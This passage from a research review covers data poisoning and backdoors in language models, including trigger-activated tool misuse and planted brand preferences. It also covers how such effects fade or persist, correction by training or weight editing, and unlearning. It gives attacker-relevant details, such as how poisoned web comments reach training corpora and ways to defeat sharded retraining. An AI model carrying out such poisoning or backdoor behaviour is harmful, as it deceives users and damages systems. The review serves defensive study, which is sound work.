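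Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this realistically represents an attack through web text. The experiment showed that a conditional behaviour can survive safety training, but not that most do, and later results have been mixed. In the study by Souly and colleagues, for instance, a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened during further training on clean text.

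Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. They installed a backdoor by fine-tuning the model to misuse its tools, for example by transferring money or deleting files, when a certain place name or language appeared. Then they fine-tuned the model on a second, unrelated backdoor, as a defender who did not know the original trigger might do. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived in full, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then disabled almost all the original backdoors that remained.

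That result differs sharply from the impression left by *Sleeper Agents*, but it isn't a replication. The models, behaviours and training all differed, and installing a second backdoor is far from ordinary post-training. Attackers can also adapt by installing several backdoors together. Groups of up to four were harder to remove, and installing the second backdoor afterwards erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also cite work by Cui and others (2026) on backdoors whose gradients align with those of clean tasks. The formula for $\Delta m$ implies that ordinary training would tend to strengthen these backdoors.

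### A planted preference that mostly faded

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of planted preference before and after fine-tuning. They wrote 60 questions, with answers favouring one side, about each of three pairs of rivals from the earlier study (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they put 40 questions in the pretraining data and used the other 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on chat and safety conversations that contained no poison.

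The test compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability of the same answer with the brand names swapped. Clean models chose the planted brand a little over half the time. The table shows the increase in that rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, at the highest and lowest of three doses.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after |
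|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of the planted preference after fine-tuning and the largest kept 14%. The effect before fine-tuning was about the same at every size, so the larger models had not kept less because they learned less. A heavier dose did not protect the preference either. In the largest model, 2.6 points of the preference remained with a hundred times as much poison, compared with 2.3 at the lower dose. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs, so remainders this small are hard to tell from zero.

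Most of these figures come from poison laid out as a transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a data filter could easily detect. Poison without the labels worked about as well before fine-tuning, with an increase of 18.2 points in the largest model. After fine-tuning, the largest model showed no increase (−0.3 points), but the smallest still showed an increase of 9.0 points.

Graf and colleagues also estimated whether such text could get into a training set through comments on ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

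1. A crawled page accepts comments: 3.4%, from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl.
2. The comment survives when software extracts the text of the page: 71.9%.
3. The page then passes the filters for form, language and quality: 5.5%.

The product is 0.13%, the share of crawled pages that an attacker could reach in the final data by trying to comment on every one. This is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would need to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored pages with their own text rather than posting on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam protection or moderators.

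The planted comments also make up a smaller share of tokens than of documents. They averaged 37.5 words. If the pages carrying them averaged 750 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.0065% of the text, well below the highest dose in the training experiments. To match those experiments, an attacker would also have to devote every comment to the same pair of brands.

### Why the results differ

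Zhang and colleagues' finding of persistence is compatible with Graf and colleagues' finding of fading. A planted preference that falls from 19.0 points to 2.6 has mostly faded, but it would still count as persistent under Zhang and colleagues' definition if the remainder was measurable.

A trigger probably helps a behaviour survive. Ordinary conversations almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they have little in common with the prompts that set it off, and the interference formula predicts that training on them will change the backdoor little. Conversations about cars, or about which product to buy, overlap much more with a planted preference for Citroën. Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. The original behaviour survived unchanged only when the original and new backdoors had different types of trigger, and never when both had the same type, such as two place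 names. However, backdoors with the same type of trigger also made the model produce the same phrase when the trigger appeared, which may have caused some of the overlap.

The amount of poisoned data does not explain why the results of the two studies of planted preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues split about 100 million poisoned tokens among as many as 100 comparisons, which is one or two million each. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens for a single pair of brands, and it still lost most of the preference.

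Model size has shown no consistent effect either. Larger models kept less in Graf and colleagues' experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern except in context extraction, where larger models were more vulnerable. Neither group trained a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot, so we can only guess whether the downward trend seen at 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters extends to such systems.

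The remaining possible explanation is the content of post-training, which none of these studies varied on its own. More stages do not necessarily remove more. Zhang and colleagues added DPO and still found the planted beliefs, while supervised fine-tuning alone removed most of the preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. The two studies used fine-tuning conversations from different collections. If the models learned from one collection to give balanced answers to questions about rival products, that would have weakened a brand preference even if the conversations never mentioned the brand. The same conversations might have no effect on a false date. To test this explanation, researchers would need to give copies of one poisoned model different kinds of post-training and test a preference, a false fact and a backdoor in each.

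### Whether a faded falsehood is gone

A fact can disappear from a model's answers and later return without the model being trained on it again. Palit and colleagues trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose home towns and employers came from the same lists as B's. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still learning about the new people, and then slowly declined.

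Early in fine-tuning, all the new facts shifted the model's hidden states in the same direction, towards the new answers. The model still stored the old facts, but it now scored the new answers higher. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, this common shift became a hindrance, and further training partly reversed it. The slower decline came from changes specific to each old fact, which kept accumulating. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

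The researchers saw a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B's recall of true facts that it already knew. Recall recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were about which companies made real products. The researchers attribute the lack of recovery to the product names, which hint at the kind of company that made each product, so the common shift stayed useful. Even with the product facts, removing the largest single component of each weight update brought back most of the lost facts. A falsehood stored in the same way could presumably return too, and a developer who tested the model during the collapse would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

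O'Neill and colleagues found similar traces. They picked out 54 cases in which a model had been taught a fact by repetition and later failed every question about it. In the median case, the sentence stating the fact kept 69% of the log-probability increase from the original training. Huang and colleagues found signs of the old trigger in the middle layers of a model that no longer acted on it.

The faded brand preferences may be different. In Palit and colleagues' simplified memory, the correct answer for most old facts still ranked above others from the same list, even at the lowest point of the collapse. A common shift should likewise raise or lower Citroën and Renault together and leave the preference between them visible. But when Graf and colleagues compared those two answers, the preference had shrunk, which looks more like erosion than a temporary loss of access.

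But they also changed the format of the test, questioning each model in the format of its poison before fine-tuning and in the format of a chatbot conversation afterwards. The preference may therefore have become tied to the old format, much as a backdoor is tied to its trigger. It would take little work to check this by asking the fine-tuned models the same questions as plain transcripts.

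## Correcting a falsehood with true statements or weight edits

A developer who knows about a falsehood can train the model on the true statement instead of waiting for the falsehood to fade. This should fairly easily change the model's answer to a direct question about the fact. It is less obvious whether the model will use the corrected fact in other tasks, or what else the correction will change.

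In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught models false capital cities, played a guessing game with them, and then trained them on the truth.

### A game that depends on the capital

The researchers trained matched copies of each model, one with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" in its training data and the other with true statements in the same positions. The main comparison used 1,000 of these statements for each targeted country. Both copies of the two smallest models also trained on 465 true statements about each targeted country. False text made up about 35% of the training data for the poisoned copies of these two models, far more than an attacker could expect to achieve on the web.

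These doses allow a rough check of the counting argument for learned falsehoods. With 100 false statements against 465 true ones, a model minimizes its loss by giving the false capital a probability of 0.18. In separate runs with the same recipe, Qwen2.5-0.5B's average preference for the false capital over the true one was 0.17. With 1,000 false statements, the predicted probability is 0.68 and the measured preference was 0.61. The direct test counted an answer as false whenever the false capital scored higher, so it can give a result of 100% even when the preference is only about three to two.

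The game works as follows:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from training.
2. A program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?"
3. For each question, the program compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as replies. It also asks about the other four cities, to cancel out any general preference for one of the two words.
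4. The program picks the city that best fits the seven answers.

Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions. The false capital can beat the true one only if at least three of the model's answers to those four questions fit it, or if two do and it wins a tie-break. The program's rule never changes, so any difference in its picks comes from the model's answers. The models never saw the game in training.

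| Model | Direct choices of the false capital | False picks in the game, true → false training | Correct picks, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
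| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models chose the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but false training raised the share of false picks in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of the falsehood's influence disappeared when the task changed from naming the capital to judging groups of cities. The model still chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when completing the sentence with one of the eight cities, but on a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for models trained on the truth.

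The true statements left in the data don't explain this gap, because the models picked false answers only slightly more often in two further runs without those statements. A more plausible explanation is that the false statements used just five sentence templates. Slocum and colleagues also found that repetitive documents taught models to recite a claim more than to use it.

A correct direct answer did not guarantee a correct decision either. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still scored the true capital higher than the false one in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital. The true capital's average lead in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, so the model was passing the direct test on facts it had nearly lost.

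Many of the extra errors also looked unrelated to the falsehood. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false answer only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the city that best fits all of them may be a third one.

A poisoned model may also answer a simple question correctly but repeat the falsehood when the question is asked differently. One model correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso, but when the prompt told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the answer matched the false capital 63 times when the prompt asked for the capital first, and once when it asked for the answer alone. The two formats also differed in wording and permitted length, but step-by-step answers clearly should be checked separately.

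### What true statements repaired

The researchers first tried training poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for another 2,048 updates on geography statements about other countries, leaving out the false statements. The number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The researchers do not explain the increase, but the extra statements may have made the models more likely to begin their answers with a city name.

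Training on the true statements worked much better on the direct question. After the same number of updates, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But their game accuracy was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the answer but not the decisions built on it. This wording obscures the fact that the corrective training destroyed the models' ability to make those decisions. The poison had left most of that ability intact, as the poisoned models scored 81.1–93.5% in the game before correction.

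The corrected models had largely lost the ability to answer this kind of question, and the surviving falsehood was not the main cause of their failure. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that confusing them made no difference, the models were right only 39.1% of the time.

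Clean models may not have been damaged because their weights needed to change less. A clean model already gives the true capital a high probability, so another true sentence barely changes its weights. In this experiment, the false statements had replaced all the true ones about the targeted countries, so the poisoned models had much more to relearn. The extra training may also have done some damage by itself. In one of the three runs, the published figures imply that training on unrelated statements left game accuracy no higher than about 62%.

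The result was much less severe when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones. Correction then raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some of the clean models also lost ability under the same training, so the poison may not have caused even this smaller loss. Poisoning from web text will usually be closer to this case, because planted pages seldom replace every accurate one.

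The poisoning still had an effect after the correction. The median lead of the true capital was about 5 nats in the corrected poisoned models, compared with 13 to 17 in clean models given the same training. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the corrected poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the clean models on 72.

The collapse to 10.8% was observed in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one type of fact and in three training runs. Tian and Rizoiu had planned to test nine combinations of model and fact, but six failed the entry test for the game before any poisoning. In two of the other three, some clean models also fell below the required accuracy after correction. Corrected Llama and Gemma models lost decision ability whether or not they had been poisoned, so a narrow, repetitive correction can damage even a model that has no falsehood to remove.

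The correction lasted, at least on the direct question. After Llama and Gemma trained on another 512,000 tokens that never mentioned the targets, neither model gave a false capital on any of 48 factual tests.

Matched controls also changed the apparent effect on general knowledge. After training on false statements about a capital, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower than before on MMLU, a broad academic test, but only 0.31 points lower than after the same amount of training on true statements. Most of the loss came from the extra training, but without the control someone could easily have blamed it on the falsehood.

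### A false story with a forgotten number

Real misinformation often contains several claims, and correcting one may leave the rest in place. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people over bushfire offences, including 24 charged with lighting fires on purpose. Facebook users misreported this as 183 arrests for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions or ordinary background text, then gave 12 prompts about the fires to three copies of each kind. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers from copies trained on the posts, compared with 3 for the corrected versions and 1 for background text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave 183 as the number of arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133,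 so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct figure of 24 led to false claims of arrests in 7 of the 12 answers. Passages that inflated the figure to 183 but correctly referred to charges led to no such claims, although 5 of the 12 answers repeated the number. Either error can therefore persist without the other.

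The researchers also asked the models how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, a quarter of the way through training on the posts and again at the end. Replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. The researchers then checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100, both above the true figure. But wrong results rose from 78 of 96 checks to 86, because most of the models that stopped saying 183 said 133 instead, which is also above both thresholds.

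Tian and Rizoiu think this shows that the model forgot the number but kept the gist. However, models trained only on background text also drifted towards 133, and their wrong results rose from 55 to 68. Part of the effect therefore came from guessing rather than from the misleading posts. The arrests are better evidence that the false story lasted, since the other models rarely mentioned them.

Models trained on corrected posts did not learn the complete truth either. They usually described charges instead of arrests, but none reported the correct figure of 24 at the end. They had read the corrections in place of the false posts, so the experiment shows what accurate text might prevent, but does not test whether it can repair a model that has already learned the falsehood. Giving the poisoned models the correct legal categories in the prompt removed the arrest claims in all 12 answers tested.

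### Writing a new fact into the weights

Weight editing tries to avoid the side effects of further training by calculating a change for a particular fact. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

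1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record the hidden states and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes the right answer less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state from the first run and see how much of the lost probability returns.

In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. Meng and colleagues infer that these modules retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the subject's name.

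ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a module as a memory that turns a key, $k$, into a value, $v$. The key $k_*$ represents the subject, averaged over 50 random lead-ins. The method searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the new answer probable without changing how the model completes "The subject is a". It then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

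where $C$ summarises the keys that the module normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the new fact is in place. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

Another subject with a fraction of 0.1 receives a tenth of the edit. Similar keys therefore interfere with one another, much as they do in ordinary training.

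MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. It adds

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

to the weights. The matrix $K_1$ contains the keys of the new facts, and $R$ contains the differences between the desired values and the current ones. $C_0$ represents the existing memories and controls how strongly the method protects them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error to balance new facts against old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

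MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts in one batch into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model then gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in succession, the model's accuracy was 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

### Edits that change one answer

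A correction should also update whatever follows from it. For example, correcting the location of a company's headquarters from Geneva to Lyon should also change the country from Switzerland to France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this and found that prominent methods often failed to update related facts. The formula helps explain why, since an edit targets one subject's key and a related question may depend on another subject's key. Slocum and colleagues' edited models similarly made little use of implanted claims in related tasks.

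Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that these side effects arise mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations. The affected facts may not look related to the edited one, so checking only obviously related facts could miss them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested an even simpler consequence of an edit, whether the model handles negation correctly. After an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one widely used set of facts, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% of the time after "is not". When the edit used "is not English" instead,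 the model still answered "English" to the positive question 81.5% of the time.

The model processes the name before it reads "is" or "is not", so the edit supplies the same value in both cases. Later layers could still account for the negation, but they often did not. Editing in a denial of the false answer could therefore make that answer more likely, so a developer should edit in the true answer instead.

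Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four sets of facts, but their results do not fully support this. On one set, Wiki-Counterfact, the same model and method gave the new answer 77.5% of the time after "is" and only 6.2% after "is not". Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary training also handles negation badly, so the problem is not limited to editing. But a similar weakness appeared in a second test that did not use negation. On the first set of facts, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but correctly judged the same statement true or false only 37.3% of the time.

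### Editing in realistic use

Many earlier evaluations made editing look more reliable than it was, because they gave the model the correct preceding words when testing each word of the answer and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let the models write freely and stop on their own. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the desired answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

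Yang and colleagues edited models on questions the models had answered wrongly, so they tested correction rather than the planting of new falsehoods. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier work. One method pulled the average down by scoring 1.2%, while ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, and a simple form of fine-tuning 61.1%. Yang and colleagues did not separate wrong guesses from learned falsehoods, so their results cannot show which are easier to correct.

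When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate across the methods and three models fell to about 9%. Fine-tuning still averaged 40.5%, but neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2% on any model. Models edited with these two methods also lost nearly all the unrelated facts in the test. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%.

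The order of the edits matters because each one changes the weights that earlier ones depend on. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that as edits to GPT-J accumulated, they increasingly affected other facts, and the model lost some of its earlier edits. It lost roughly a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

Newer methods perform better but have not solved the problem. RoSE, from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), outperformed the alternatives over short series of edits, but its overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still describes forgetting and collapse as weaknesses of existing methods for long series of edits. Its alternative, LightEdit, retrieves the relevant corrections when a question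 arrives. This avoids accumulating changes in the weights, but a correction works only when the system finds it.

### Checking a correction

Training on true statements is a reasonable remedy when developers know the falsehood and people mostly ask about it directly. It is more likely to work if the original training data included accurate text about the subject. The corrective material should probably vary in form, since O'Neill and colleagues found that repetitive later training did more damage to earlier knowledge. Weight edits may be enough for a few isolated facts, but the results of successive editing are a reason not to use them for routine maintenance.

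An audit should begin with answers that the model writes freely, because comparing the scores of the true and false answers can be misleading. In one experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, a poisoned Llama model asserted a false capital 17 times, and in ten of those cases it had scored the true capital higher. The questions should come in several wordings, and some should require the model to state the fact before using it, as in the test about Chile's currency.

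Auditors also need tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it. For the bushfire story, they would check the alleged arrests separately from the number, and ask for a summary of the fires as well as the police figures.

Developers should run the same tasks before and after the correction. Outside an experiment, they usually have no clean model with otherwise identical training, but they can keep the uncorrected model for comparison. In the capital experiment, that comparison would have shown the fall from more than 81% to about 11%, while testing only the direct question would have made the repair look nearly perfect.

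## Retraining without the poisoned data, and the problem of finding it

Even after Tian and Rizoiu corrected their poisoned models, those models behaved differently from models that had never learned the falsehood. The surest way to get a model without such traces is to train a new one on data that doesn't contain the falsehood. Researchers in machine unlearning use this retrained model as their standard, but retraining takes a lot of computation, so they look for ways to match it with less. Even retraining removes the effects of only those bad documents that the developers have found.

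### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a training procedure $A$ turns a dataset $D$ into a model $A(D)$, and a developer later wants to remove the influence of some examples, called the forget set $S$. Retraining without them gives the model $A(D\setminus S)$. An unlearning procedure instead modifies $A(D)$ to produce a model $U$.

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. The standard for unlearning is therefore a distribution of models rather than one set of weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires an unlearning procedure to produce models with exactly the same distribution as models trained without $S$. This is exact unlearning, and retraining from scratch without $S$ achieves it by definition.

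Approximate unlearning allows a gap. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal version, which researchers adapted from the theory of data privacy. A procedure achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta ,$$

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in R]+\delta .$$

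The set $R$ might contain all the models that name Sydney as the capital of Australia. If 1% of retrained models would do so, then with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ the chance that the unlearned model does so is at most about 2.7%. But if 90% of retrained models would still name Sydney, because other documents in the data do, then the same guarantee means that at most about 27% of unlearned models could be free of the error, so a procedure can satisfy the definition and still leave the error in place.

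The definition is also stricter than a developer needs to remove a falsehood. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple model in which each training example has its own weight. That weight is exactly zero if the model was never trained on the example, so even a tiny remainder reveals that it was. This is a serious failure if the example was somebody's medical record, but a remainder from a false sentence does no harm if it is too small to affect any answer.

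Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. They propose using "untraining" for reversing the effect of the particular examples in $S$, and reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept those examples represent. If $S^{\text{full}}$ is the set of all training examples of the behaviour, the standard for untraining is $A(D\setminus S)$ and the standard for unlearning is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$.

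Suppose 250 pages in a corpus repeat a hoax and the developers have found 50 of them. Untraining those 50 should give the model that training on the rest of the corpus would have produced, and that model would still have learned the hoax from the other 200. Unlearning the hoax should give a model equivalent to one trained without any of the 250. The two goals coincide only if the developers have found every page. A user who asks a company to delete her photographs wants untraining, and she knows which photographs she means. Developers dealing with poisoned data usually want to remove the effects of all of it but have found only some of it, which is the problem of corrective unlearning.

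The distinction affects how developers should test the result. A common privacy test is meant to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. A model might pass this test on all 50 known pages and still repeat the hoax. However, Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed definition can be hard to apply in practice, because developers may not be able to say what belongs in $S^{\text{full}}$.

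### What it costs to start again

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) calls exact retraining of large language models computationally prohibitive. This judgement is common in the field but usually comes without a cost estimate, and companies seldom publish what their training runs cost. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so pretraining the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens would take about $2.5\times10^{23}$ operations. If one AI chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, that is roughly 170,000 chip-hours, or about a week on 1,000 chips. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would need a hundred times as much computing for the same text. After pretraining, the developers would also have to repeat the post-training and the safety tests.

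Retraining can fairly be called prohibitive if a company has to do it whenever a user asks it to delete something, but less clearly so if the aim is to remove a harmful falsehood from a widely used model. Large developers train new models from time to time anyway, so they can leave the bad documents out of the next one at little extra cost, though the existing model stays poisoned until then.

Developers can avoid some of the retraining by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. A checkpoint from before the first bad document is unaffected by any of them, so repeating the training from there without the bad documents still achieves exact unlearning. The saving depends on when the bad documents appeared. If they were all in Olmo 3's midtraining data, the developers would have to repeat at most about 3% of the training. If a single bad document appeared at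 a random point in pretraining, they would have to repeat half of pretraining on average. With 250 documents scattered at random, the first appears on average after only 0.4% of the text, so they would have to repeat almost all of it.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method, SISA, to make later deletions cheaper. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
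2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, let all the models vote or average their predictions.

To delete a training example, only the model whose shard contains it needs retraining, and that model can restart from the checkpoint saved before the slice containing the example. With 20 shards, removing one bad document requires retraining 5% of the system, or less when using checkpoints.

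Poisoned documents seldom come alone. With $m$ equal shards and $k$ bad documents scattered at random, the expected share of the system that needs retraining is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{k}.$$

| Bad documents | Share to retrain with 20 shards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 250 | 99.9997% |

With 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the chance that at least one of the 20 shards contains none of them is about 1 in 18,500. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the method stops saving time once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards. An attacker could also abuse deletion requests, for instance by spreading them over every shard to force a full retraining. *Hard to Forget* (2021) examines poisoning attacks aimed at unlearning methods.

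Using more shards doesn't solve the problem. To keep retraining down to 5% with 250 bad documents, developers would need nearly 5,000 shards. Even a corpus as large as Olmo 3's would then give each model only 1.2 billion tokens, too little to train a good model. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, accuracy on simple tasks fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.6 times as fast as retraining on shopping records and 2.5 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.4 times as fast, and the system's top five guesses missed the right category 19 percentage points more often. A sharded chatbot would also have to run all 20 models for every word it wrote.

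Sharding might help more by limiting the effect of poisoned data before it is deleted than by speeding up retraining afterwards. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 20 shards, each model trains on about 12 of them, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues even 100 were too few to create a backdoor. However, an attacker who knew about the shards could plant 20 times as many documents, and Bourtoule and colleagues did not test sharding against poisoning, which they explicitly left out of their study. They did find that grouping the data most likely to need deletion saves time. Developers could also group data by source, keeping all pages from one website in one shard. A poisoned site would then affect only one of the 20 models, and the others could outvote it.

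### Deletion with a certificate

Certified methods change an existing model and come with a proof that the result satisfies the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition. Guo and colleagues proved this for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Their method relies on a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training stops at that point, $w^*$, where the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example leaves the others pulling in a known direction, and the method estimates where the new lowest point lies:

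$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gradient of the removed example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves in each direction. The estimate is exact for some linear models and slightly off for others. The developers hide this error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

This doesn't carry over to language models. Their loss has many low points, so retraining has no single endpoint, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, names this as a key barrier to certified unlearning in deep networks. The size of the Hessian is also a problem, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

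*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives an unlearning method whose proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. The method fine-tunes the model on the retained data, caps the size of each update, and adds random noise to the weights at every step. After enough steps, the noise drowns out whatever the forget set contributed. Ordinary fine-tuning then repairs the damage to the model.

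The largest network they treated in full had about 20,000 parameters and sorted small photographs into ten categories. They removed a random tenth of its training data with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. Accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps and then recovered quickly. The network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining. The advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 passes compared with 30 for retraining. In a larger network, they applied the method only to a small set of new layers. The other layers were frozen and had learned only from separate, public data, so the certificate still covered the whole network. Reaching 60% accuracy on a set of 100 categories took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

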